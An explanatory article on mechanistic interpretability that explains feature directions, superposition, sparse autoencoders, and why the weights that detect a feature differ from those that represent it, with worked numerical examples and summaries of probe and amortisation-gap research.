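# Features as directions in activation space: detecting weights, representing weights and activating inputs

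## What does it mean to call a feature a direction?

A feature direction is a direction in the space of an artificial neural network's internal activity that corresponds to some property of the network's input, such as whether a text is in Arabic script or whether a film review is favourable. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a network does by working out what its parts compute. Researchers often find feature directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the activity of the first. For each candidate feature, a sparse autoencoder provides one set of weights that detects the feature, another set that represents it, and a collection of inputs that activate it. Researchers treat all three as evidence of what the feature means, but they can support different interpretations.

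### Activation vectors and dot products

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes the steps in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary; "cat" might become 1777. An embedding matrix, which acts as a lookup table, replaces that number with the token embedding, a list of numbers that often has more than a thousand entries in current models. The list then passes through the model's layers. Each layer computes an update, partly from the other tokens in the text, and adds it to the list. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the list into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.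 A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, so that after "the cat" the model might give a high probability to "sleeps".

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token position. A vector with two entries can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. A vector with a thousand entries is an arrow in a thousand-dimensional space, which we can't picture, but the arithmetic is the same.

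Most of that arithmetic consists of dot products. To take the dot product of two vectors, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results: for (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) it is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The vector (0.6, 0.8) has length one, and a vector of length one is a direction. The dot product of an activation vector with a direction gives the amount of that direction in the activation. Zero means that the two are at right angles, and a negative number means that the activation points the other way. Braun writes this as a split,

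z = z⊥ + αf,

where f is the direction, α is the dot product of the activation z with f, and z⊥ is whatever remains at right angles to f.

The parts of a transformer read the residual stream by taking dot products. Each logit is the dot product of the rescaled final activation with a vector for one vocabulary token. Neurons, the units of a transformer's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), work similarly. In the simplest design, a neuron takes the dot product of the activation with its input weights, adds a constant, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The neuron then adds its value, times a fixed vector, to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. So even a single neuron uses different vectors to read from the residual stream and write to it.

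### Why researchers expect directions

Word embeddings gave the first famous hint that a feature could be a direction. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as though one direction represented gender. This pattern is less general than the example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, scored 75% on one set of analogy questions and below 30% on a larger one.

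Linear probes test for directions more systematically. Researchers collect activation vectors for which they already know the answer to some question, and fit a weight vector whose dot product with the activation predicts that answer. A small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello stores the board along directions, but early linear probes missed them because they were trained to classify stones as black or white. Their accuracy was only 62–75%, which looked like evidence against directions. Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to classify each stone as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, and accuracy rose to 99%.

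Most later work starts from the formulation of Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They call a representation linear if each feature f_i has a direction W_i of its own, and if the network represents several features at once by the sum

x_f1 W_f1 + x_f2 W_f2 + …,

where x_f1 is the strength with which feature f1 is present. Only this step, from features to activation vector, has to be linear. Working out whether a sentence is sarcastic may take many layers of nonlinear computation; the claim concerns the format in which the network stores the result.

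Elhage and colleagues expect networks to favour this format because of how layers work. A neuron that compares the activation with a template responds more strongly the better the match, so a layer naturally produces graded amounts along a direction. The next layer can then pick out the feature with a single dot product, whereas a feature in a more complicated format would take several layers to recover. Directions may also help a network apply what it has learned about a feature to inputs unlike those in its training. These advantages make directions likely but not necessary, since Elhage and colleagues also construct nonlinear representations that a network with several layers can read.

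### More features than dimensions

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but a language model presumably represents far more concepts than its activation vectors have entries. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network fits in more features by storing them along directions that are almost at right angles. The number of such directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with n. However, features stored this way interfere with one another, because a feature that is present also has a small component along the directions of others.

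Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent 80% of the time), it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

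Superposition works better when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at a time. Consider five features whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of about 0.31, and directions two corners apart have one of about −0.81. If a single feature is present with strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, and the false readings are 0.31 along the two neighbours and −0.81 along the other two. Adding a small negative constant and then applying a ReLU removes all the false readings. If two features that are not neighbours are present together, each with strength 1, their own readings fall to 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.62. Any threshold low enough to keep the two true readings also keeps this false one.

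The hypothesis also offered an explanation for an old problem, that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If features lie along directions that do not line up with the neurons, each neuron will respond slightly to many features. The individual entries of the residual stream are no better as units of meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it and write to it, and get a model with the same behaviour but different entries.

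Since the autumn of 2026 several researchers have disputed this account of neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image model that supplied many of the classic examples. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of them are after later improvements in architecture, with no change in model size or training data. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons in language models contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. These results bear on whether a network's own neurons already supply useful directions or researchers need a second network to find them. They are not evidence against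 directions themselves, since a neuron writes along a fixed vector.

### The sparse autoencoder

Bricken and colleagues trained such a second network. Their subject was a transformer with a single layer, a residual stream of 128 entries and 512 MLP neurons, and they set out to decompose the vector of 512 neuron activations as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i.

Here x is the activation vector, b is a constant vector, each d_i is a direction, and f_i(x) is a number that gives the strength of feature i in x. The sum runs over many more features than there are neurons: 4,096 in the version they examined most closely and 131,072 in the largest. With so many terms, countless combinations would rebuild x equally well. Requiring nearly all the f_i(x) to be zero for any given x makes the problem tractable.

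A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds the numbers and the directions together. Its encoder computes the strengths,

f_i(x) = ReLU( W_e (x − b_d) + b_e )_i,

and its decoder uses them to build an approximation x̂ of the original vector,

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d.

The matrices W_e and W_d and the bias vectors b_e and b_d are what the SAE learns. Column i of W_d is the direction d_i, and b_d is the constant b of the decomposition. Each unit i of the SAE is a latent. Training adjusts the weights so as to make the following loss small, on average over a large collection of activation vectors (8 billion in this case):

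‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x).

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with total latent activity and so pushes most latents to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Bricken and colleagues also fixed the length of each d_i at one. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty without making the latents any sparser, since halving every f_i and doubling every d_i leaves x̂ unchanged.

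For example, a toy latent in two dimensions might have encoder weights (1, 0.5), an encoder bias of −1 and decoder weights (0.8, 0.6), with b_d set to zero. On the activation (2, 1), the encoder computes 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the latent is on and adds 1.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.2, 0.9) to the reconstruction. On the activation (0.5, 0.5), the encoder computes 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, which ReLU turns into zero, so the latent adds nothing.

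"The feature" can refer to three different things in these equations. The encoder weights are row i of W_e and, together with the biases, determine whether latent i is active and how strongly. The decoder weights are column i of W_d, the vector that the latent adds when it is active. In most papers, "the feature direction" means this vector. The activating inputs are the texts on which f_i(x) is above zero.

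The formula for f_i(x) does not contain the decoder weights, so once an SAE is trained, they don't affect which inputs activate the latent. Training does link the encoder and decoder weights, because a latent that activates on the wrong inputs or adds the wrong vector makes the reconstruction worse. But Bricken and colleagues left the two free to differ, and in practice they do. The activating inputs also depend on which texts researchers choose to run through the model.

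The SAE's loss contains no term for how the model later uses the activation. Bricken and colleagues were therefore able to use latents' effects on the model's output as an independent check on their interpretations. For the same reason, a latent could in principle capture a regularity in the data that the model doesn't use.

### What counts as a feature

Researchers use "feature" to mean at least five different things, and disagreements about whether features are directions often arise because writers are using different meanings.

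In everyday use, a feature is a property of the input. Elhage and colleagues started from this meaning but had trouble saying which properties qualify. If any function of the input counts, an arbitrary mixture like "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". Restricting features to properties that people understand would exclude any that a network such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, may have learned but chemists have not discovered. Lee and colleagues use the word for any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. This definition is practical for sorting papers, but it makes what counts as a feature depend on what researchers have thought to look for.

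Elhage and colleagues tentatively preferred to define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is "slightly circular", because it defines features by how networks represent them. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues in a personal essay, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), that the definition makes sense only if the world really divides into such properties and a large enough network would give each of them a single direction. Interpretability research ought to test both assumptions. The definition is also hard to apply, because nobody can say how large the network must be.

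Bricken and colleagues treat features as the members of a "basic set" of meaningful directions, from which more complicated directions can be built. On this reading, features are directions by definition, and the open question is whether a basic set exists. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a network is in some deep sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

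Other researchers think of features as the variables of the computation a network carries out, like the variables in a program. Smith gives the example of a loop counter, which tracks how many times the program has repeated a step. A direction could represent such a variable, and the variable could play a simple part in the computation, without matching anything in the input or output. In that case, no collection of activating texts would make its meaning clear. This definition is hard to apply because a trained network comes without source code, and several programs may describe the network equally well, each with its own variables.

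Finally, many papers call the latents of a trained SAE its features. This usage is precise, but it makes a feature depend on the size and training run of a particular SAE. Smith gives a small example of how a latent can differ from a variable of the network. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes, which takes six directions. An SAE with enough latents may learn nine, one for each combination, such as red circle or blue square. Each of the nine would have activating inputs that are easy to describe, but none would be one of the model's own six variables. Smith therefore calls the direction an "atom" and keeps "feature" for whatever the atom stands for. The word "latent" allows the same distinction, and evidence is then needed to show that a given latent stands for a given feature.

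### One-dimensional or linear

The slogan "features are directions" conflates two claims, as Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, a single quantity that can be larger or smaller. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, however many dimensions they have.

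Olah defines the mathematical sense with two conditions. Composition as addition means a network represents two features together by adding their vectors. If u stands for "French" and v for "legal document", then u + v stands for a French legal document. Intensity as scaling means a longer vector in the same direction stands for more of the same feature, so 2u stands for a stronger case of "French", not for a different feature such as "Italian". Olah also considered requiring that the network can read a feature's intensity with a linear function, allowing for some noise, but was unsure how to formulate this and left it out.

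Olah regards linearity as much the deeper of the two claims. Most interpretability methods can adapt if some features need several dimensions, as the days of the week seem to, but if linearity fails, even basic questions such as how to think about a network's weights are open again. The evidence from probes and from steering (adding a vector to the activations to change the output) still holds if some features are multidimensional, because it is evidence for linearity. Within a multidimensional feature, each fixed meaning still lies along a ray from the origin, and a probe for that meaning will find it.

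The correction also changes how serious a given counterexample is. Lee and colleagues list circular representations of weekdays in transformers alongside an "onion" representation that Róbert Csordás and colleagues found in GRUs, an older kind of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. A circle conflicts with the idea that features are one-dimensional, but it need not violate either of Olah's conditions. The onion violates one of them, intensity as scaling, because the length of the vector changes what it means. Braun describes the onion's layers as standing for qualitatively different classes rather than different degrees of the same thing. The onion comes from controlled experiments with small recurrent networks, so it proves that gradient-trained networks can depart from linearity but is weak evidence of how often large transformers do.

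### Some features or all of them

The claim that networks represent features as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Smith distinguishes a weak form, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. A great deal of evidence supports the weak form. Lee and colleagues tabulate studies that found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, truthfulness and grammatical number, among other features, in models from several developers. However many such cases there are, they don't establish the strong form, because researchers have mostly looked for features where they expected a direction.

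The strong form matters because some ambitious plans depend on it. For example, Elhage and colleagues raised the idea of making a model safe by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous. This requires every relevant feature to be a direction. It also requires what Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption, that each direction has a single meaning which people can understand in isolation. The first requirement could hold without the second, since the loop counter could lie along a direction and still make no sense outside the computation it belongs to.

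Smith's main argument against the strong form comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A system represents a rule explicitly if some part of it encodes the rule, as a cell in a spreadsheet does. It represents the rule tacitly if its behavior fits the rule because of many mechanisms, none of which encodes the rule. Dennett argued that some knowledge has to be tacit, because a system that looked up every rule would need further rules for applying the ones it looked up, and so on without end. Smith gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. When it chooses move A over move B after a long search, the choice may depend on the outcomes of thousands of continuations it searched. The reason for the choice then lies in the workings of the whole system, and there may be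 no vector that encodes it.

How much this weakens the strong hypothesis depends on the definition of "feature". A defender can reply that only what the network encodes counts as a feature, and that all such features are still directions. But then a complete list of features would no longer be a complete account of what the network knows, which is what made the hypothesis attractive. AlphaZero is also a favourable case for Smith, because its programmers wrote the search by hand. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in the weights of a language model, and offers the example only as clear proof that tacit computation exists. It does seem safe to draw the narrower conclusion that failing to find a direction for deception would not show that a model cannot deceive, although finding one would show that it represents deception. Smith therefore sees feature-finding as useful for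 turning up examples of worrying behaviour, but is sceptical of it as a guarantee.

Braun judges the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformers, though Braun's version also requires directions to keep their meaning across contexts and to be independent of one another. In a September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues also take the counterexamples to count against the strong form. They criticize the weak form too, because they think nobody can refute it. Whenever a feature turns out not to be a direction, a defender can say that it was not one of the "some" features it covers. Yet they counted 612 papers by December 2025 that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", 447 of them from that year, and many of these, including work on SAEs, invoke it simply to justify linear methods.

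They propose testing specific claims instead of asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. Each claim must name a model, a location in that model, a feature and a set of data, and say whether it is about how a representation is formed or how it is used. A claim about formation holds if a linear function of the activations predicts the feature to within a stated error, which is what a probe tests. A claim about use holds if changing the representation changes the model's output in the corresponding way, which only an intervention can test.

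The answer to this question varies from case to case. In work the survey discusses, Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a linear function could recover relations between things often mentioned together in the training data, such as a country and its capital, but failed for rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive. According to Lee and colleagues, it is still unknown why linear structure appears in some cases and not in others. Existing theory doesn't settle the question either, because the mathematical arguments that training should produce directions apply to the last layer, just before the unembedding, whereas experiments have mostly found the clearest directions in the middle of the network.

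## Why do the weights that detect a feature differ from the weights that represent it?

Under superposition, feature directions overlap, so the best vector for detecting a feature is usually not the one that represents it. If all the directions were at right angles, a single vector could do both, because the dot product with a feature's direction would measure only that feature.

### Two overlapping directions

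Suppose a two-dimensional activation space holds two features, with directions d1 = (1, 0) and d2 = (0.6, 0.8). If their strengths are a1 and a2, the activation is

x = a1 d1 + a2 d2 = (a1 + 0.6 a2, 0.8 a2).

The obvious way to measure feature 1 is to take the dot product with d1, which gives a1 + 0.6 a2. When only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, the reading for feature 1 is 0.6, a false alarm. The vector w1 = (1, −0.75) does better:

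x · w1 = a1 + 0.6 a2 − 0.75 × 0.8 a2 = a1.

This reading is exact no matter how strong feature 2 is, because w1 is at right angles to d2. But w1 does not point in the same direction as d1. The usual measure of how closely two vectors align is their cosine, which is their dot product after rescaling both to length one. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The cosine of w1 and d1 is 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees.

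w1 would be a poor choice for decoder weights. When feature 1 is present alone at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), but a latent that used w1 for both encoding and decoding would add (1, −0.75) to the reconstruction. Using d1 for both would reconstruct feature 1 correctly, but the latent would also activate when feature 2 is present without feature 1.

The angle between a feature's direction and its exact detector grows quickly as the two features overlap more. If two feature directions have cosine c, the exact detector for either one has a cosine of √(1 − c²) with its own direction and a length of 1/√(1 − c²). For c = 0.95, the cosine is only 0.31 and the length is 3.2. The detector also multiplies any random noise in the activation by its length. With noisy activations, the most accurate detector for feature 1 therefore responds somewhat to feature 2 in exchange for less noise. The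 best balance depends on the data. If feature 2 never occurred, d1 itself would be the best detector. The direction that represents feature 1 is the same in all these cases.

### Too many directions for an exact detector

An exact detector for a feature needs a dot product of 1 with that feature's direction and 0 with every other feature's. If we add a third feature to the example, with direction d3 = (−0.6, 0.8), only the zero vector in the plane is at right angles to both d2 and d3, so feature 1 no longer has an exact detector. In n dimensions, a feature has no exact detector when the other features' directions span the whole space, which they generally do once there are more features than dimensions.

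A ReLU can remove some of the error. The dot product of w1 with d3 is −1.2, which ReLU turns into zero. As long as only one feature is present at a time, w1 followed by ReLU still measures feature 1 exactly, at any strength. But if features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, the dot product with w1 is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which ReLU also turns into zero, so the latent doesn't detect feature 1.

Feature 2 is harder to detect because its direction lies between the other two. Any vector that has a positive dot product with d2 also has one with d1 or d3, so removing the false alarms takes a negative bias as well as ReLU. Measuring along d2 and subtracting 0.6 keeps the latent at zero when feature 1 is present alone at strength 1. But it also lowers the correct reading for feature 2 from 1 to 0.4, and feature 1 at strength 2 still produces a false reading of 0.6.

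With some combinations of features, no choice of weights and threshold can detect a feature correctly in every case. Features 1 and 3 together produce the activation (0.4, 0.8), while feature 2 alone produces (0.6, 0.8). A detector for feature 1 must give a higher reading on (0.4, 0.8) than on (0.6, 0.8), which is possible only if its first weight is negative. But then feature 1 alone gives a lower reading than an activation with no features. These errors are tolerable if features are sparse, because features 1 and 3 then seldom occur together.

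### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had met this problem in brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguished filters from patterns in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from many measurement channels, such as the electrodes in an EEG. A pattern gives the strength and sign of the signal in each channel. A latent's encoder weights are a filter, whose output is then thresholded, and its decoder weights are a pattern.

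The simplest example from Haufe and colleagues has two channels. Channel 1 records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 leaves the brain signal, so the ideal filter is (1, −1). The weights are equal in size even though channel 2 contains none of the brain signal. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who reads such weights as a map of where a brain function is located and might then cut in the wrong place.

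A channel with no signal can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the average recording is (1.5, 0) under one experimental condition and (−1.5, 0) under the other, so only channel 1 differs between conditions. But the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so a classifier can use channel 2 to cancel noise in channel 1. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). Its output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone.

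Haufe and colleagues also proved a formula that turns filters into patterns:

A = Σx W Σŝ⁻¹.

The columns of W are the filters, and the columns of A are their patterns. Σx is the covariance matrix of the channels (a table of how much each pair of channels varies together), and Σŝ is the covariance matrix of the filters' outputs. For a single filter w, the pattern is proportional to Σx w, the covariance of each channel with the filter's output. In the example with weights (1, 2), Σx has rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15), and multiplying it by the filter gives (2.67, 0), with the expected zero for the second channel.

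The formula also works on the two-direction example. If a1 and a2 are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, Σx has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying it by the detector (1, −0.75) gives (1, 0), which is d1.

This recovery works only if a1 and a2 are uncorrelated. If their correlation is 0.5, the same calculation gives d1 + 0.5 d2 = (1.3, 0.4), which is tilted towards feature 2. The pattern still correctly describes how activations change, on average, when feature 1 gets stronger, but part of that change comes from feature 2, which tends to accompany it. The formula also can't be used to check whether the filter extracted the intended signal.

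### Linear probes and differences of means

A linear probe is a filter, so its weights don't have to point along the direction that represents the feature. Marks and Tegmark (2023) drew this conclusion for language models in *The Geometry of Truth*, while looking for a direction that represents whether a statement is true. They ran LLaMA-2 models on simple statements, such as sentences that place a city in a country, and fitted probes to the activations.

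The standard way to fit such a probe is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights to predict the labels "true" and "false" as well as possible. Suppose that truth has a direction θt, that some unrelated feature has a direction θf not at right angles to it, and that the unrelated feature varies from statement to statement regardless of truth. Logistic regression will then tilt the probe away from θt to reduce the interference. As an alternative, Marks and Tegmark subtract the mean activation on false statements from the mean activation on true ones:

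θmm = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

The unrelated feature is equally strong on average in both groups, so it cancels out of the difference between their means, θmm, and leaves θt. The classifier for further statements of the same kind instead uses θmmᵀ Σ⁻¹ x, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their group means. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the pattern back into a filter, the same type of classifier as the one with weights (1, 2) in the brain-recording example.

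The difference-of-means probes classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark also changed the activations along each probe's direction to make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false, and the difference-of-means directions changed the output more than the logistic regression directions did. The two-direction example shows why a detector can be a bad direction for interventions. Adding d1 to an activation raises feature 1 by 1 and doesn't change feature 2. Adding the detector (1, −0.75) raises feature 1 by 1.56 and lowers feature 2 by 0.94.

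A difference of means, like any pattern, picks up whatever else differs between the two groups. Marks and Tegmark suspected that models represent how closely two things are associated, as Beijing and China are. Close association correlates with truth in statements of the form "the city of X is in Y", but with falsehood once "not" is inserted. They therefore also trained probes on plain and negated statements together, to reduce the influence of association.

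*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) proves that for yes-or-no labels, the pattern and the difference of means are the same direction. If a share p of the examples is positive, the covariance of the activation with a label of 0 or 1 is p(1 − p)(μ⁺ − μ⁻), which is a multiple of the difference of means. This identity uses the true labels, whereas the formula of Haufe and colleagues uses the output of the fitted filter, so the match is only approximate for an actual probe.

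*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports how closely a probe's pattern matches the difference of means for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two language models. The probes classified activations as "recovering" or "failed". The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99 in both models. The median cosine between the pattern and the probe's own weights was only 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the two were typically more than 70 degrees apart. The weights also depended more on the training questions. When each probe was trained five times on overlapping sets of questions, the least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the patterns. This stability makes the pattern a better description of how the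 two classes differ, but it isn't evidence that the model uses that difference.

Another study from November 2026, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested directions between the filter and the pattern, using a family of methods with one parameter that moves the direction gradually from one to the other. On the image dataset Waterbirds, where the goal was to specify a concept while leaving out an unwanted one, results improved steadily as the direction moved towards the pattern. The filter can work better for sorting examples into classes, and Braun notes that logistic regression may separate the classes better than the line between their means. The choice of feature direction therefore depends partly on whether a researcher wants to read the feature or change it.

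### Tied and untied weights

Researchers using probes can choose a filter or a pattern after collecting the data, but those using an SAE have to decide before training whether the encoder and decoder may differ. In 2023, one group allowed them to differ and another did not.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used tied weights. Their SAE computes c = ReLU(Mx + b) and then x̂ = Mᵀc, so each row of M both detects and represents a feature. They expected the detecting and representing directions to be the same or very similar. Tying the weights also halved their memory use and left only one vector per feature to interpret. They found no loss of performance on residual-stream activations, but some loss on MLP activations.

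Bricken and colleagues, who worked with MLP activations, left the encoder and decoder weights untied because they argued that the two do different things. Neel Nanda agreed in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, explaining the difference with a "detection" direction and a "representation" direction. The two are the same if all representation directions are at right angles to each other, but superposition makes that impossible, so the best detection direction has to account for interference from other features.

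Nanda checked whether this happens in practice. The replication used another one-layer language model with 2,048 MLP neurons, and an SAE with 16,384 latents and untied weights. After excluding latents that almost never switched on, Nanda found a median cosine of 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder weights, with a second, smaller cluster of latents around 0.75. Two random vectors with 2,048 entries typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the encoder and decoder weights are clearly related. But the median angle between them is about 60 degrees, much larger than in the two-direction example.

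A latent can respond strongly to its own direction even when the cosine between its encoder and decoder weights is low. One commenter on Nanda's post pointed out that for frequently active latents, both in this SAE and in the one that Bricken and colleagues studied, the dot product of encoder and decoder weights was close to 1. In the two-direction example, the exact detector also has a dot product w1 · d1 of 1, although the cosine is 0.8. If the decoder weights have length 1 and the dot product is 1, a cosine of 0.5 means that the encoder weights have length 2. The encoder then responds at full strength to the latent's direction and also has a component of length 1.73 at right angles to it, which can cancel interference.

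The two vectors can also differ for reasons other than interference. About 60% of the latents in Nanda's SAE activated on fewer than one input in ten thousand. Their encoder weights nearly all pointed in one direction, while their decoder weights pointed in many. Nanda found the same encoder direction in a second SAE trained from a different random start, but could not find a meaning for it. The same commenter suggested that these latents were on their way to never activating at all. On this account, the sparsity penalty pushes the encoder weights of every useless latent towards the direction that makes it activate least often, but has no such effect on the decoder weights. Nanda found this persuasive, though nobody in the discussion tested it. Among latents that do work, some fail to activate on inputs that a more specific latent covers, and this effect, called absorption, could explain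 part of the difference instead of interference.

Newer SAEs on larger models show the same separation. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured the cosine between the encoder and decoder weights of latents in two published SAE collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The average for Gemma-2-9B was about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. For Llama-3.1-8B it was substantially lower at every depth. The two collections were trained separately, so the difference between them may not come from the language models. In both collections, the expectation behind tied weights, that the two directions should be nearly identical, fails on residual-stream activations too. Liu and Deng therefore treat a feature as a pair of vectors, one that reads from the residual stream and one that writes to it, instead of identifying it with its decoder weights.

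### The amortisation gap

Untied encoder weights can reduce interference, but they are still a single set of weights for every input. A more accurate method would work out the strengths afresh for each activation. Given the decoder directions as the columns of a matrix D, sparse coding searches for the list of strengths s that minimises

‖x − Ds‖² + λ Σ |s_i|.

This has the same form as the loss of an SAE, except that the strengths are optimised separately for each activation x. An SAE instead learns one function that computes the strengths for all inputs, a shortcut that statisticians call amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost compared with the best sparse solution. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), for this gap to be zero, the encoder must be flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal list of strengths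 for every activation.

The relation between the two methods is close. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, showed that common SAE encoders amount to a single step of a standard iterative algorithm for sparse coding. Starting from strengths of zero, and with non-negative strengths, the first step is

s = ReLU(η Dᵀx − ηλ),

where η is the step size. (This version drops a factor of two, which η and λ can absorb.) The result is an SAE encoder with tied weights, since Dᵀ contains the decoder directions. Each further step computes what the current strengths fail to explain, x − Ds, and corrects the strengths accordingly. In the two-direction example, with only feature 2 present at strength 1, η = 1 and no sparsity penalty, the first step gives the familiar false reading of 0.6 for feature 1. The next four steps give 0, 0.22, 0 and 0.08, so the false alarm dies away. The exact detector (1,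 −0.75) achieves this correction in a single step, but only because there are no more features than dimensions.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a single linear step followed by a nonlinearity cannot close the gap in general. The theorem covers N features stored in fewer than N dimensions, M, where two or more features can be present together. It also assumes the directions are spread out well enough for exact sparse recovery to be possible.

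Suppose, for contradiction, that an encoder recovers every permitted combination exactly, and take N activations that each contain a different feature on its own. Write the encoder's readings before the ReLU in a table, with one row per activation and one column per latent. The diagonal entries must equal the true strengths, and the others must be zero or negative so that ReLU removes them. When features 1 and 2 are present together, the reading of latent 1 is the strength of feature 1 plus the entry that feature 2 produced for latent 1, because dot products add. That reading must be correct, so the added entry must be zero. The same argument applies to every pair, so all the off-diagonal entries are zero and the N rows are linearly independent. But the encoder computed each row as a linear function of an activation with only M entries, so at most M rows can be independent, which is a contradiction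 when N is greater than M.

The three-feature example has the same structure. The reading of −1.2 caused an error only when two features occurred together.

O'Neill and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case result. A one-step encoder must fail on some sparse combinations, but these may be rare among the ones a network produces. Earlier theorems showed that simple encoders can succeed with high probability if the combinations are random and the weights start close enough to the true directions. The size of the gap therefore has to be measured experimentally.

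They first tested it on artificial data, with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 features present at a time. They scored each method by matching its latents to the true features and averaging the correlations. When the methods were given the true directions and had to find only the strengths, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than a standard SAE encoder. Optimising the strengths for each input, with the decoder fixed, scored highest. When the methods had to learn the directions as well, sparse coding recovered the strengths more than 10% better than the SAE. When the encoders had known strengths to predict, the larger encoder's advantage was slightly greater with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

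The evidence from a real language model is more mixed. O'Neill and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE, a version with a hidden layer in its encoder, and a sparse coding model on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents. The version with a hidden layer had a lower reconstruction error than the ordinary SAE (0.055 against 0.061) with fewer latents active per input (31 against 36), although twice as many of its latents never activated (22% against 11%). They scored interpretability by having one copy of GPT-4o describe each latent and another use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The median score was 0.83 for the version with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the ordinary SAE and sparse coding. Sparse coding should come closest to exact inference, and O'Neill and colleagues attribute its low score to poor optimisation. They have no explanation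 for the high score of the hidden-layer encoder, so the result doesn't establish that a smaller amortisation gap makes latents easier to interpret.

Keeping the encoder weak may also have an advantage. Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger methods and chose the SAE, partly because it scales to billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself can't access. Exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and a neural network is certainly not doing that. An SAE encoder has much the same form as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at picking out features. O'Neill and colleagues reply that limiting the encoder in this way is too restrictive, since many rounds of attention and MLP computation produced the activations.

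Both sides have a point, because a single neuron in the next layer can compute only one dot product and a nonlinearity, but several later layers together can compute more. Settling the disagreement would take interventions that test whether the rest of the model responds to the features that only a stronger encoder finds. Accurate descriptions of when a latent activates can't settle it.

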